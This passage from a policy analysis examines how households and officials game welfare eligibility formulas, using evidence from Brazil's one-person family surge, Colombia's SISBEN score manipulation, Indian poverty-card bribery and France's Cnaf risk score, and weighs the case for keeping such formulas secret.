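Brazil's national audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União, explains the effect with an example. Under the original Auxílio Brasil rules, a mother with no income, a teenager and a baby would have received 335 reais, and a person living alone with no income would have received 105. With the minimum of 600 reais per family, both households received 600. A couple who registered as one family also received 600, but they could receive 1,200 if they registered as two people living alone. Bunching would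 appear as an excess of one-member families.

The number of one-person families in Brazil's national registry of low-income families rose by 77 percent between January 2020 and August 2023, according to *Avaliação dos procedimentos de inclusão e de averiguação cadastral de famílias unipessoais* (2023), an audit by the federal comptroller, the Controladoria-Geral da União. By then, they made up 15.2 million of the 42.8 million registered families, or 35.4 percent. In the 2022 national household survey, only about 16 percent of homes had a single resident.

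The 35.4 percent is a share of registered families, many of whom did not receive the cash benefit. People also register for other programs with higher income limits, such as cheaper electricity. Among families that Auxílio Brasil paid in August 2022, 4.9 million, or 24.4 percent, had one member. The two shares describe different groups a year apart, so they don't show that the share rose from 24 to 35 percent.

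The Tribunal de Contas da União concluded that the flat minimum was the main cause. It noted that families who joined the program in January and February 2022 averaged only 2.1 to 2.2 members, compared with more than three under the old Bolsa Família. It also estimated from survey data that 17.6 million families were eligible in 2022, while the program paid 21.1 million that October. The auditors warn that the 3.5 million difference is a statistical estimate, not a count of improper payments. Some of it may come from poor families that split and were paid twice, rather than from payments to people who aren't poor.

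At least part of the increase has more innocent explanations. Adults who really lived alone had little reason to register for 105 reais, but much more reason to register for 600. The pandemic also made the registry less reliable. The government suspended its regular reviews in March 2020, and the share of up-to-date records fell from 85 percent in January 2019 to 58 percent in October 2021. Many people registered remotely, and the registration app suggested a family composition taken from pandemic emergency aid records, which already split families up. A person could therefore end up with a one-person record by accepting the app's suggestion.

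However, new registrations by people who really live alone can't fully explain the number of one-person families in the registry. The 2022 census counted about 72 million occupied homes. If 16 percent of them had one resident, about 12 million Brazilians of all incomes lived alone, fewer than the 15.2 million one-person families registered. Some of the gap may come from outdated records, homeless people, and relatives who share a house but keep their money separate.

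The most direct sign of splitting comes from the registry's history. The Controladoria-Geral da União found that 2.3 million people registered as one-person families had, at some point between October 2021 and July 2023, belonged to the same registered family as someone else who was now also registered alone. They made up 15 percent of all one-person families. Couples separate and adult children leave home, so not all of these records are false, but the figure would be surprising if the payment rule had played no part.

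In October 2023, the comptroller's staff also interviewed 1,192 people with one-person records, or their relatives, in 60 places, mostly at home. In 36 of those places, at least half of the people in the sample appeared to live with someone else. One woman in Planaltina do Paraná lived with her husband and shared expenses with him, yet had confirmed in January that she was a family of one. In Tucuruí, a brother and sister received separate benefits while living in the same house with eight other people. These results don't represent the whole country, because the auditors picked people whose records already looked suspicious. Not every false record was a deliberate lie. In seven of the places, including Tucuruí, most of those interviewed said nobody had told them the rules for registering as a one-person family.

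Splitting also changes who gets the money. Four adults who share a house can register as four families and receive 2,400 reais, but a mother can't register her baby as a separate family. The Tribunal de Contas da União points out that the program prioritized children, but most of the additional spending went to people registered as living alone.

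## Officials and interviewers who alter scores

In Georgia and Brazil, families asked for the new interviews and registered their relatives separately. In Colombia, the clearest evidence of manipulation points to the local officials who ran the interviews and kept the records.

### Colombia's poverty register

In the 1990s Colombia introduced a poverty score called SISBEN, the Spanish abbreviation for System of Beneficiary Selection. It ran from 0 for the poorest families to 100 for the richest. Urban families that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance and, after 2002, for a wider range of programs, including food for the elderly and help with school costs.

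The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the software that calculated the scores. Each municipality decided when to hold interviews, sent interviewers door to door in the poorer neighborhoods, and processed the forms itself. Camacho and Conover studied records from 1994 to 2003 for about 18 million urban residents, roughly 40 percent of Colombia's population.

The weights, which Camacho and Conover print in full, show how far a family could lower its score without help. Income relative to the minimum wage was the largest single item, worth up to 13.7 points, and two questions on schooling were worth up to 23.6 more. An interviewer can't see income or schooling, so a family could lie about more than a third of the score. Household appliances were worth at most 4.7 points, so a family with a score of 52 could hide every appliance it owned and still miss the cutoff. A clerk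 could get the same family in just by changing the top earner's schooling from complete secondary to incomplete primary, which took off 5.7 points.

### From extra interviews to lower scores

In the register's early years, the number of interviews rose around mayoral elections, most noticeably before the 1997 election. Many Colombians believed at the time that having an interview was enough to qualify for benefits, so a mayor could please voters by sending interviewers to their homes, without changing any answers. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt.

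Sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency gave municipal administrators the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, the number of people at each score had changed smoothly around the cutoff of 47. In 1998 it dropped sharply exactly at the cutoff, with many more people just below it than just above. Camacho and Conover estimate that this drop was more than ten times as large as any gap in the previous four years, and that it had almost doubled again by 2001. The surges in interviews before elections disappeared at about the same time.

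This timing suggests that knowing the formula made scores easier to alter. It doesn't prove that secrecy would have prevented the cheating, because the public was also learning in those years that a low score mattered more than an interview.

### Traces in the records

Camacho and Conover applied the formula to the recorded answers and compared the results with the recorded scores to find out whether someone had typed over the final scores or changed the answers behind them. The housing, utilities and education parts of the score matched for at least 97 percent of households. The number of households also dropped sharply at 47 in the recomputed scores, so most of the false information must already have been in the answers.

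The demographic part of the score, which includes income, matched for only 89 percent of households. Nearly three-quarters of the mismatches came from the minimum wage, which a clerk had to type into the software. Entering too high a figure would make every family in the batch look poorer. But 720 municipalities had at least one such mismatch, and many of these may have been honest mistakes.

In a few places, somebody overwrote the scores. Four municipalities in the same department had whole-number scores that the formula can't produce, all below the cutoff and averaging 20. Eight municipalities had most of the families with a total score of zero, a score that real answers are extremely unlikely to produce. Those eight had 14,354 such families, and the zeros appeared after 1998.

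An official who wants to qualify many people quickly can also reuse one set of answers that works. Camacho and Conover looked for families whose scores on all four parts matched another family's in the same municipality and month. They flagged the matches that made up an unusually large share of the month's interviews, in the top fifth. The flagged records covered about 415,000 people, 97 percent of whom scored below the cutoff. In a 1993 national survey, only half of respondents would have scored that low. Interviews after 1997 accounted for 91 percent of the flagged records, though those years are only six of the ten in the data.

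Some of these matches are probably innocent. A top-fifth limit would flag some places even if nobody cheated, and poor families in the same settlement may well have the same floors, water supply and schooling. An innocent explanation is harder to find for the municipality that recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. These people lived in different neighborhoods, but their records had the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk. Neighbors copying each other's answers could not have produced this, and if individual interviewers had been selling answers, their superiors would probably have noticed. Most likely, someone with control over the municipality's data created or approved the records.

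Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people had false scores by 2003. That equals a third of the number who should have qualified according to household surveys, and they put the cost at about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. Even if all 415,000 suspicious records were false, they would account for only about one in seven of the three million. The evidence of centralized fraud is strong where it was found, but there is no such evidence for most of the estimated false scores.

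### Recession and better targeting

Colombia's economy shrank by 4.2 percent in 1999, so some families really did become poorer. Because a recession should have affected other data too, Camacho and Conover applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003. They found no cliff at 47 in any of them. The surveys are much smaller than the register, with 9,000 to 20,000 urban households each. The published curves are also smoothed, which can hide a sudden drop, but Camacho and Conover report that the unsmoothed data had no cliff either. By 2003 the survey scores had risen, as expected after a decade of overall growth, while scores in the register had fallen.

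The records give little support to another possible explanation, that municipalities became better at finding poor people to interview. Apart from the election peaks, the number of interviews in each class of neighborhood stayed roughly constant, with a slight rise in the poorest areas after 2000. Municipalities that interviewed later were not poorer than those that interviewed earlier. Camacho and Conover also used the 1993 population census to compare city blocks in one municipality with a large cliff. The blocks interviewers reached after 1998 had been no worse off than those they reached before.

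A recession or a better choice of neighborhoods would move people toward lower scores across the whole range, so neither explains why the movement stops exactly at 47. Camacho and Conover also simulated all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that the formula does not create a sharp drop there.

### A mayor's choice

Camacho and Conover explain the shift from extra interviews to altered scores with a model of a mayor who wants to win votes. The mayor chooses *n*, the share of interviews to hold before the election, and *p*, the share of people above the cutoff whose scores to lower. Extra interviews help only voters who are below the cutoff, and altered scores help only those above it. The cost of each grows with its square, because heavy use is more likely to attract attention. The mayor does best by increasing each one until a little more would cost as much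 as it gains, which gives

n = K × F / η  and  p = K × (1 − F) / c.

*F* is the share of people below the cutoff, η is the cost of holding interviews early, and *c* is the cost of altering scores. *K* measures what the mayor gains by pleasing voters. It is larger when the benefit matters more to voters, when holding office is worth more, and when a few votes are more likely to decide the election.

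Suppose half of the people are below the cutoff and the two costs are equal, so the mayor uses both methods equally. If releasing the formula cuts the cost of altering scores to a quarter, the mayor alters four times as many scores, but the number of early interviews stays the same because *c* doesn't appear in the equation for *n*. In this model, the release can therefore explain why the cliff appeared but not why the surges in interviews stopped. Camacho and Conover attribute the end of the surges to voters' growing awareness that an interview alone was not enough.

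Colombian mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party's candidate or run for another office later. Voters could accept a benefit and then vote for someone else because the ballot was secret. Camacho and Conover suggest that officials still had leverage over voters because a family needed an interview, then a card, and then enrollment in the insurance program, and officials could delay the later steps.

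The model predicts more cheating where elections are close. To test this, Camacho and Conover compared each municipality with itself over several elections, using the winner's margin in the previous election to measure competition. The average margin was about 18 percentage points. When a municipality's margin was one standard deviation (18 points) narrower, the cliff in the six months before the next election was 0.18 standard deviations larger, an increase equal to roughly 15 percent of the average cliff.

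The estimate comes from only 132 observations, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.34. If mayors were cheating to win votes, competition should matter less at other times, so Camacho and Conover repeated the test for two other periods. The estimate was about −0.03 for the preceding November to April and 0.07 for the campaign months one year earlier. Neither is distinguishable from zero, but with errors this large, 0.07 isn't clearly different from the original estimate of 0.18 either.

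Cheating also seems to have been slightly less common where officials were watched more closely. In the published version of the results, municipalities with more community organizations or higher newspaper circulation had smaller cliffs, by 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the measure. This evidence is weaker than the election results because it compares different places and because the newspaper figures are from 2004, after the period in question.

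### What Colombian families may have done

Some families probably lowered their own scores. Camacho and Conover cite a study by Bottia and others that found manipulation by individuals in the next version of the register. They accept that lying by families, or help from sympathetic interviewers, could have lowered scores in general. They blame officials because neither explains why the cliff appeared in 1998, exactly at the cutoff.

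That argument is good but incomplete. An official with the pamphlet could pass on its contents, and a family that learned the weights could aim just below 47 by lying about its income or schooling. On the form, this would look the same as a clerk changing the answers later. The link with close elections makes it likely that politicians were involved, but politicians can coach voters as well as alter their records. Only the copied answers and impossible scores clearly come from someone handling the data.

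We also don't know how many of the people who got in through altered scores were too well off to deserve it. In the 1993 survey, people with a score of 47 lived on an average of only 15 percent of the minimum wage per person, so families just above the cutoff may have been very poor too. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that lowering the score of a family in real need could have done good. But an official looking for votes has no particular reason to choose the neediest families.

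### Why a longer rule can work worse in India

In Colombia, officials had to enter answers that produced the right score, but in other programs officials apply the rule themselves and can ignore it. India's states issue Below Poverty Line cards, which give access to subsidized food and fuel, health care and other benefits. Households are supposed to meet official criteria to get a card, but the local official who hands out the cards can ask for money.

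In *Targeting with Agents*, Niehaus, Atanassova and colleagues (2013) argue that adding criteria to an eligibility rule can make targeting worse. More criteria usually predict poverty better, but they can make the rule harder to enforce.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a rule with one criterion would classify 80 of 100 households correctly, and a rule with ten criteria would classify 90 correctly. An official can sell a card to an ineligible household for 10 dollars, but pays a 200-dollar penalty if an inspector finds out. With one criterion, the inspector checks one fact and catches one improper card in ten, so the expected penalty is 20 dollars and the official follows the rule. With ten criteria, the inspector must establish ten facts, and the official can claim an honest mistake about one of them. If the inspector now catches only one improper card in fifty, the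 expected penalty falls to 4 dollars and selling cards becomes profitable. Suppose the official then ignores the rule for half of the households and classifies only half of those correctly. The longer rule now classifies 45 + 25 = 70 households correctly, ten fewer than the shorter one.

The longer rule would still be better if the official were honest, or if the extra criteria were as easy to check as the first. Niehaus and colleagues therefore collected data on bribes and rule-breaking in Karnataka to see whether the conditions for their argument held. Households further from qualifying were less likely to have a card and paid larger bribes to get one, so the rule had some influence. But both effects were weak, and violations were widespread. The small difference in bribes suggests officials ran little extra risk when they sold a card to someone who didn't qualify.

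Rule-breaking can be useful if officials judge who is poor more accurately than the rule does. According to *Targeting with Agents*, such judgment was at best a minor factor in Karnataka. Cards were only weakly related to signs of poverty outside the official criteria, and the poor received a much smaller share of them than they would have if officials had followed the rule.

*Bribes, Bureaucracy and the Case for a Universal Basic Income* (Batabyal, 2026) reports that 75 percent of the survey's respondents said they had paid a bribe for a card. With bribes this common, many eligible households were probably paying for something they were entitled to. People could also get cards without paying a bribe. Joshi, a reporter for the newspaper *Deccan Herald*, reports that a Karnataka minister told the state assembly that 73 to 75 percent of the population held these cards, and that successive governments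 had added people without properly verifying them.

The survey gives better evidence about who was responsible than the Colombian records do, because a household that paid a bribe must have had an official's cooperation. It doesn't show who suggested the payment. Some ineligible households may also have got their cards by lying to an honest official, and those households might lie to a researcher too. More importantly, the survey didn't compare a longer rule with a shorter one, so it found conditions in which extra criteria could do harm but didn't measure that harm.

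### Rules that officials can check

A change in India's old-age pensions offers a more direct test. Until 2007 the national program was for elderly people who were "destitute," which the guidelines defined so loosely that local officials could choose almost anyone poor. The government then required the household to hold a Below Poverty Line card instead. *Do more transparent eligibility rules improve public program targeting?* (Asri, Michaelowa and colleagues, 2020) compares pensions in seven states before and after this and similar reforms, using about 12,400 survey responses from elderly people. Targeting errors fell more where the criteria became clearer and easier to verify.

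Asri and colleagues counted a pension as an error if it broke the official rule, whether or not the recipient was poor, so a pension paid to a household that had bought its card counted as correct. Many people in Karnataka paid for their cards, so part of the corruption may have moved from the pension to the card. Not all of the errors were due to corruption, either. Asri and colleagues cite their own work in Bangladesh, where officials who lacked information about applicants chose people they knew personally.

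Some researchers now exclude traits that are hard to verify, even if they predict poverty well. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) starts with variables from existing proxy means tests and drops total income, food insecurity, fertilizer use and the age of the house, partly so that governments can hold program staff to the rules. By that standard, Colombia should have left out income, the most heavily weighted item in its score.

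Bribery also affects the choice between targeting the poor and paying everyone. Hanna and Olken's calculation in favor of targeting assumed that officials apply the formula honestly. Lawson and Spears (2026), in *Redistribution, Rent-Seeking, and the Welfare Effect of a Universal Basic Income*, added bribes to a similar model, using the Karnataka data. As Batabyal describes the results, adding bribery changed the best policy from paying about 63 percent of the population to paying everyone. In the model, bribes took up to 8.3 percent of the poorest households' income and 0.3 percent of the richest's. The model with bribes also came closer to explaining why so few of the poorest households held cards.

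The conclusion depends on officials having nothing to sell when everyone qualifies. But someone still has to register people and deliver the money, and an official who can delay either step may be able to demand payment.

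## Keeping the formula secret

Households learn the questions when they are interviewed, so a government can hide only the weights and the cutoff. Nearly all governments hide the weights. According to Banerjee and colleagues, only a few staff members in Jakarta know Indonesia's formula, and the government has never released it for any of its targeting censuses. Governments differ more in whether they hide the cutoff. In Colombia's first SISBEN, the urban cutoff of 47 was known, but local officials did not receive the weights until after July 1997.

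### What a household expects to gain

Secrecy lowers how much a household expects to gain from changing one answer, as the earlier invented example showed. The family scored 76 against a cutoff of 72, and 9 of its points came from its television. The benefit was worth 720 dollars. Hiding the set cost the equivalent of 5 dollars, and doing without it cost the equivalent of 100.

Suppose the government publishes the weights but not the cutoff, and the family thinks the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 95. Without the television, its score would fall from 76 to 67, which helps only if the cutoff is between those scores. The chance of that is 9 in 45, or 20 percent, which is worth 144 dollars. If the family couldn't hide the television, it would still gain by giving it up. Now suppose the weights are secret too, and the family thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the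 television adds 9 points and that otherwise it adds none. The perceived gain drops to 5 percentage points, as in the earlier example, so hiding the television is worthwhile but giving it up is not.

Secrecy also changes which families have a reason to lie. If everyone knows the formula, a family with a score of 60 has no reason to hide its television because it already qualifies. A family with a score of 90 gains nothing either, because hiding the television only lowers its score to 81, which is still too high. Only families within 9 points above the cutoff benefit from hiding it. Under a secret formula, families at all of these scores may see the same small chance of a gain and hide their televisions. The false answers at 60 and 90 don't change who gets the benefit, but they make the data less accurate.

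### Evidence from Colombia and Indonesia

In Colombia, the cliff at 47 appeared soon after the government gave the formula to municipal administrators. Only they received it, so comparing the periods before and after its release can't show how families would respond to a published formula.

The comparison is confounded even for officials. Camacho and Conover describe growing public awareness of the cutoff, which gave voters more reason to want their scores lowered. The cliff kept growing after 1998, which could mean that knowledge of the weights spread slowly between town halls, or that demand for low scores kept rising.

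It is also unclear how secret the weights were before 1997. Municipalities already had the software that calculated the scores, so a clerk could in principle have entered the same form twice with one answer changed and seen how much the score moved. If clerks could do this, the pamphlet only saved them work. The lack of a clear cliff before 1998 suggests that few tried, perhaps because voters weren't yet asking for lower scores.

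Indonesia kept its formula secret more successfully, because staff in the capital calculated the scores. Banerjee and colleagues searched the media for any mention of the formula or its variables and found none. They suggest that complexity and secrecy can keep real responses small, which would fit the steady television sales. But the formula was secret in every province, so sales may have stayed steady for another reason, such as families valuing a television more than a slightly better chance of a benefit. An experiment in Kenya, covered in a later section, did compare people who knew a formula with people who didn't.

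### When an uncertain rule works better

The argument for secrecy is much older than poverty scores. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of a subject the examiners would test, so that they would study all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) shows when this reasoning holds.

In their model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier. Suppose a hospital manager can divide 10 units of effort between shorter waiting times and cleaner wards, and a public rule pays 2 dollars per unit for either task. The manager earns 20 dollars however the effort is divided, and so puts it all into the easier task. Now suppose the government will toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task pays 3 dollars per unit and which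 pays 1 dollar. A manager who works only on waiting times gets either 30 dollars or 10, while one who divides the effort equally gets 20 for certain. The average is the same, so a manager who dislikes risk will work on both tasks unless one is much easier than the other.

Ederer and colleagues prove that public rules of this simple linear kind can't get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks, even if the employer offers a menu of contracts. But a secret rule makes pay uncertain, and workers who dislike risk need higher average pay to accept that. For any secret coin-toss rule, some public rule produces the same total effort with less risk. Secrecy is therefore worthwhile only if the employer gains enough from the more even division of effort.

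A public rule is always better if any one of these conditions holds:

- The worker has no private information about which task is easier.
- The worker's dislike of risk is too weak for the uncertain rule to produce effort on both tasks.
- The two tasks don't complement each other enough to make a balanced division of effort efficient.

Ederer and colleagues also identify three settings in which a secret rule with well-chosen weights is strictly better than every public one. In the first, the worker has a small private preference between the tasks. In the second, the worker strongly dislikes risk and luck has little effect on measured performance. In the third, little is lost by putting most of the weight on one measure instead of averaging out luck across both, either because luck has little effect or because it affects both measures in much the same way. These results are for limiting cases,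 so they prove that a secret rule can be better but not that it usually is.

The model fits exams and hospitals better than poverty scores. A student who doesn't know what will be on the exam studies everything, which is what the examiner wants. A family that doesn't know whether its television or its motorcycle counts can hide both, and the tarpaulin in the Indonesian stories covers both. For a poverty score, secrecy therefore works only if it keeps the perceived gain below the manipulation cost, because spreading people's efforts more evenly doesn't help.

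### When people guess the rule wrong

People usually know something about a secret rule because they can see what happened to others. In Germany, volunteers asked the public to donate data so they could reconstruct the secret SCHUFA credit score. A poverty score is easy to reconstruct if a program tells families their exact scores. A weighted sum of 82 variables has 83 unknowns, the 82 weights and a starting value, so anyone with the answers and scores of 83 sufficiently different families can calculate them all. Families that learn only whether they qualified can make at best a rough guess at the formula.

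*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that a secret rule can be less accurate than the same rule would be if published, because households have to guess roughly how it works. Suppose every family near the cutoff owns a television, which adds 9 points to its score, and the government lowers the cutoff from 72 to 63 because it expects them all to hide it. A family with a true score of 70 is poor enough to qualify. It would get in under a published formula by hiding the television, which brings its score down to 61. If the formula is secret, it might instead hide a radio that has no weight, stay at 70 and be refused.

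Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as a rule's error rate when people respond to their guess about the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. They prove that the price is positive if secrecy changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice as large as the rule's error rate when published.

Suppose a published rule would misjudge 50 of 1,000 applicants, and secrecy changes the outcome for 120 people. Anyone who can profitably get accepted will do so if they know the rule, so all 120 go from accepted to refused. At most 50 of those acceptances were mistakes, so secrecy corrects at most 50 errors and creates at least 70 new ones. If secrecy changed fewer than 100 outcomes, it could help or hurt. It helps if most of the people who guess the rule wrong are ones it ought to refuse, and Ghalme and colleagues found examples where this happens.

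They also simulated the effect of secrecy using 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American lending website. Each simulated applicant saw some earlier decisions, guessed the rule from them and changed their application accordingly. Secrecy reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few decisions to learn from, and by about 4 points when they had 4,096. Accuracy fell even when applicants guessed well, because they change only as much as they think they need to, so a slightly wrong guess can leave them just short of the approval threshold.

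The simulation does not show how real borrowers behave, and it treated the website's own risk scores as the correct answers. More importantly, Ghalme and colleagues assume that the lender designed its rule for people who know it. Most poverty formulas are fitted to survey answers as if nobody would respond to them, so poor families don't need to hide anything to qualify. If secrecy persuades people to answer truthfully, such a formula works more as its designers intended. The loss from secrecy is mainly a danger for a government that makes its formula stricter to allow for lying and then keeps it secret.

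Such a government could avoid the loss if it knew how people would guess the formula. Ghalme and colleagues prove that an institution with this knowledge can learn a rule nearly as accurate as the best one available to it, given enough data. But secrecy makes people's responses harder to predict, because each person's response depends on what they have heard.

### Telling people part of the formula

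Later models also cover people who know part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes a model by Jagadeesan and others in which people see a randomly shifted version of the rule. In another model, by Bechavod and others, people learn only from the scores of others like themselves, so groups with less access to useful examples can get unfair results. Similarly, applicants with few connections in the loan simulation learned less about the rule. One simulated applicant would have been approved if she had applied honestly, but most of her contacts had been refused. She guessed the rule wrong, changed her application and was refused too.

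A government could start by publishing a list of the questions that don't count toward its poverty score. If Indonesian officials had announced that the final formula ignored the television question, families would have had less reason to deny owning a television, and nobody could have used the announcement to get a benefit. Such a list would help people work out which questions do count, and families may expect the next formula to use the television question. But it could reduce pointless lying without revealing the weights on the questions that count.

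### Mistakes that outsiders can't find

A family that knows neither the weights nor its score can't tell whether a mistake on its form decided the outcome. In the invented example, the family's score would rise by 15 points if an interviewer wrongly recorded an indoor tap. With a copy of its answers, the family could correct that mistake without seeing the formula. It still couldn't find out whether the software had applied the right weight, or whether a clerk had typed in the wrong minimum wage. Camacho and Conover could find such mismatches in Colombia only because they had the formula.

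Secrecy can therefore protect dishonest insiders. An official who knows the weights knows which answers to change on a form, while the family, a local journalist or a rival politician cannot check the result. If a government can't keep the formula from the people who handle the forms, hiding it from everyone else mostly prevents outsiders from catching those who tamper with them.

### The French risk score

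France's national family benefits agency, Cnaf, which pays 13.8 million households, uses a score to select recipients for checks. The score estimates how likely a file is to contain a costly error, and doesn't decide who qualifies. In a dispute over the score, the government gave fear of gaming as a reason for keeping the formula secret. In the household's choice rule, knowing this formula would help a dishonest claimant mainly by lowering the chance of being caught.

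The digital rights association La Quadrature du Net (2022) asked Cnaf for details of the algorithm, complaining that the agency had published little or nothing about the variables and their weights. In a written parliamentary question of February 2023, *Contrôle des ayants droits de la CNAF à partir de leurs données*, Saintoul asked the government for the code and a full list of variables. In its reply that October, the government described the algorithm only in general terms. It said Cnaf had to be careful about disclosure so that ill-intentioned people could not design ways around the checks.

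According to the same reply, checks in 2021 found overpayments in 740,000 cases, of which Cnaf classed 43,000, or about 6 percent, as fraud. Some fraud must have gone undetected or unproven, but many of the errors the score is used to find are probably honest mistakes. People who don't know they have made a mistake have no reason to avoid a check.

La Quadrature du Net did obtain some source code and published an analysis in November 2023, but it did not have the version then in use. According to a later question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the algorithm adds up weights ranging from −0.81 to +0.89 and converts the sum into a risk score between 0 and 1. In October 2024, the association and other organizations went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to challenge Cnaf's refusal to withdraw the algorithm. They argued mainly that the algorithm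 discriminated against protected groups.

On January 15, 2026, Cnaf published the code, including all the variables and weights, of a new model it had started using that month. *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (Cnaf, 2026) presents this as a first for the agency. Cnaf's ethics committee had discussed the model in November, and Cnaf's record of the discussion mentions strong distrust of such scores and a high risk of lawsuits across Europe.

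The dispute continued after the release. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing from February, Cnaf still defended secrecy in a brief dated January 20 and did not mention that it had published the new model five days earlier. The claimants now had the study and code, and used them to argue that the new model was discriminatory too. But they were challenging a decision about the previous model, from 2018. They had requested its code on January 28 and had not received it when they filed. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), La Quadrature du Net welcomes the publication but argues that transparency alone is not enough.

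The case was still before the court in February. In April, the country's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2026), reported that some branches of the social security system had told people late or incompletely about their use of algorithms.

Some of the new variables seem much easier to game than others. Claimants can't easily change whether they have a child over 19 or how much they received in benefits over the past year. But the score also depends on how often, and by how much, a claimant lowers the income figures the agency has pre-filled. Claimants who know this may decide not to enter false corrections, but they may also leave figures that really are too high uncorrected and lose money they are owed.

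It will be hard to measure how much claimants respond to the publication. Cnaf introduced the new model and published its weights in the same month, while it was also moving claimants to pre-filled forms. If the score becomes better or worse at finding errors, any of these changes could be the cause.

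## Changing the questions and the formula over time

When people have worked out a formula, the government can change it. It can refit the weights to new survey data, replace a trait that people lie about, or vary the questions. These changes solve different problems, though all three can look like routine updating. Refitting would be necessary even if every household told the truth, because economies change. Replacing a trait counters gaming only until people learn about the new one. Varying the questions is meant to keep people from learning how to prepare for the interview.

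In practice, the questions and formulas change little. Of the 29 asset questions in Indonesia's 2011 targeting census, 26 returned unchanged in 2015, according to Banerjee and colleagues. Colombian law requires the government to set its selection criteria every three years, but the second version of its SISBEN score used weights from a 1997 survey until 2011, and the third used weights from the 2005 census until around 2020.

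### Losing accuracy without any gaming

A formula can go wrong over time because the correlations behind its weights have weakened or because households' answers are out of date. Even with perfect weights, a form filled in three years ago doesn't show that someone lost their job last month.

Households' answers can go out of date quickly. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance*, a 2022 paper, describes a study by Hillebrecht and others in Burkina Faso that compared a proxy means test with rankings made by local communities. The test was better at first at finding households with low consumption, but it lost accuracy faster and was less accurate than the rankings after one year. The link between assets and consumption probably didn't change much in a year, so most of the loss must have come from changes in the households, and refitting the weights would not have helped much. The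 communities did better partly because they implicitly gave more weight to traits that predict future poverty.

CONPES's *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a policy document approved by Colombia's president and ministers, reports what happened when the planning department applied the third SISBEN formula to households in a national survey, who had no benefit at stake. Over about five years to 2015, exclusion error among the income-poor rose from 19.8 to 28.5 percent, and inclusion error rose from 46.8 to 49.9 percent. Lies on the benefit form can't explain these increases, since the answers came from the survey. Old weights don't fully explain them either, because income poverty was falling, so a fixed cutoff would have let in more people who were no longer poor. The formula also measured living standards rather than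 income, and when the department used a broader measure of poverty, exclusion error stayed at around 17 percent.

In the register, however, one category of dwelling accounted for 24 to 43 percent of homes, depending on the area, compared with no more than 7 percent in the surveys. The register covered 35.8 million of roughly 48 million Colombians, so the share should have been only about 10 percent even if everyone in such housing had registered.

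This comparison helps distinguish wear from gaming. Televisions are common in both the survey and the register if nearly everyone has bought one, but rare in the register and common in the survey if people are denying that they own one. The test is imperfect because false answers can spread to surveys, as they did in Indonesia, and registers go out of date. In 2016, the information on 74 percent of the people in Colombia's register was still from 2009 to 2011.

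### Why Colombia and Chile changed their formulas

| In use from | Version | Main change | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Colombia** | | | |
| 1995 | SISBEN I | One national formula | First version |
| 2005 | SISBEN II | New traits and weights, separate urban and rural formulas | Update |
| 2011 | SISBEN III | Housing class dropped, areas redrawn | Old weights and gaming |
| About 2020 | SISBEN IV | Estimated income added, groups instead of scores | Old weights, missing income and gaming |
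| **Chile** | | | |
| 1980 | Ficha CAS | Five poverty levels | First version |
| 1987–1991 | CAS-2 | About 50 traits, interviews at home | Crude method, easy to manipulate |
| 1998 | CAS-2, revised | Television and electricity dropped | No longer separated poor from non-poor |
| 2007 | Ficha de Protección Social | Earning capacity instead of assets and housing | Wider coverage, assets penalized progress |
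| 2016 | Registro Social de Hogares | Government records, broad income brackets | Gaming |

Colombia's third version is the clearest case of a government replacing traits because of gaming. SISBEN II had used the *estrato*, a class assigned to housing to set utility rates, which interviewers took from an electricity bill or similar document. According to CONPES's *Actualización de los criterios para la determinación, identificación y selección de beneficiarios* (2008), 30 percent of requests to revise a score concerned the estrato, and officials rejected most of them. Another 18 percent concerned household size, and officials rejected nearly all of those. Some of these requests may only have lacked the right paperwork, but they show where people thought they could gain points.

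Several traits, including toilet connections and children's progress at school, had stopped separating poor urban families from others, which also made the formula easier to game. Five traits, most importantly the estrato, now largely determined whether an urban family reached the two lowest levels, so a family that wanted a lower score had fewer answers to change.

SISBEN III dropped the estrato but kept household size. Its designers wanted to spread the score over many traits so that people could not easily tell which ones to manipulate, but eight of the 27 traits ended up with half the weight. Municipal offices could also calculate a provisional score before the official one came out, so staff and applicants could see which changes lowered it.

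The planning department announced the fourth version in a press release, DNP's *Aprobada reforma al Sisbén para hacer justicia social* (2016), and also promised in the full headline to punish cheats. But much of the redesign addressed a problem unrelated to cheating. Most programs were meant to reach people who were short of money, and SISBEN III had never measured income. Colombia has since begun to build the score into a wider household registry, created in June 2020, and plans to move to a universal income registry in three phases.

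Chile's government removed televisions from the score in 1998 because owning one no longer distinguished poor families from others, according to Ministerio de Desarrollo Social's *Registro Social de Hogares de Chile* (2018). The next version ignored all assets and housing. Larrañaga, Falck and colleagues (2014), in *De la Ficha de Protección Social a la Reforma de la Focalización*, explain that the planning ministry didn't want to punish families for getting ahead. They also mention that families had hidden their belongings from interviewers. The new formula predicted what a household could earn, mainly from its members' schooling and work, and adjusted this for needs such as disability.

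That replaced things an interviewer could see with things she often couldn't, such as whether a husband really lived elsewhere. Larrañaga and colleagues compared the first 18 months of records with a 2003 survey of households that had the old score:

| | New register, to May 2008 | 2003 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Households with a disabled member | 44.6% | 17.7% |
| Households headed by a woman | 39.3% | 23.8% |
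| People per household | 3.52 | 4.14 |

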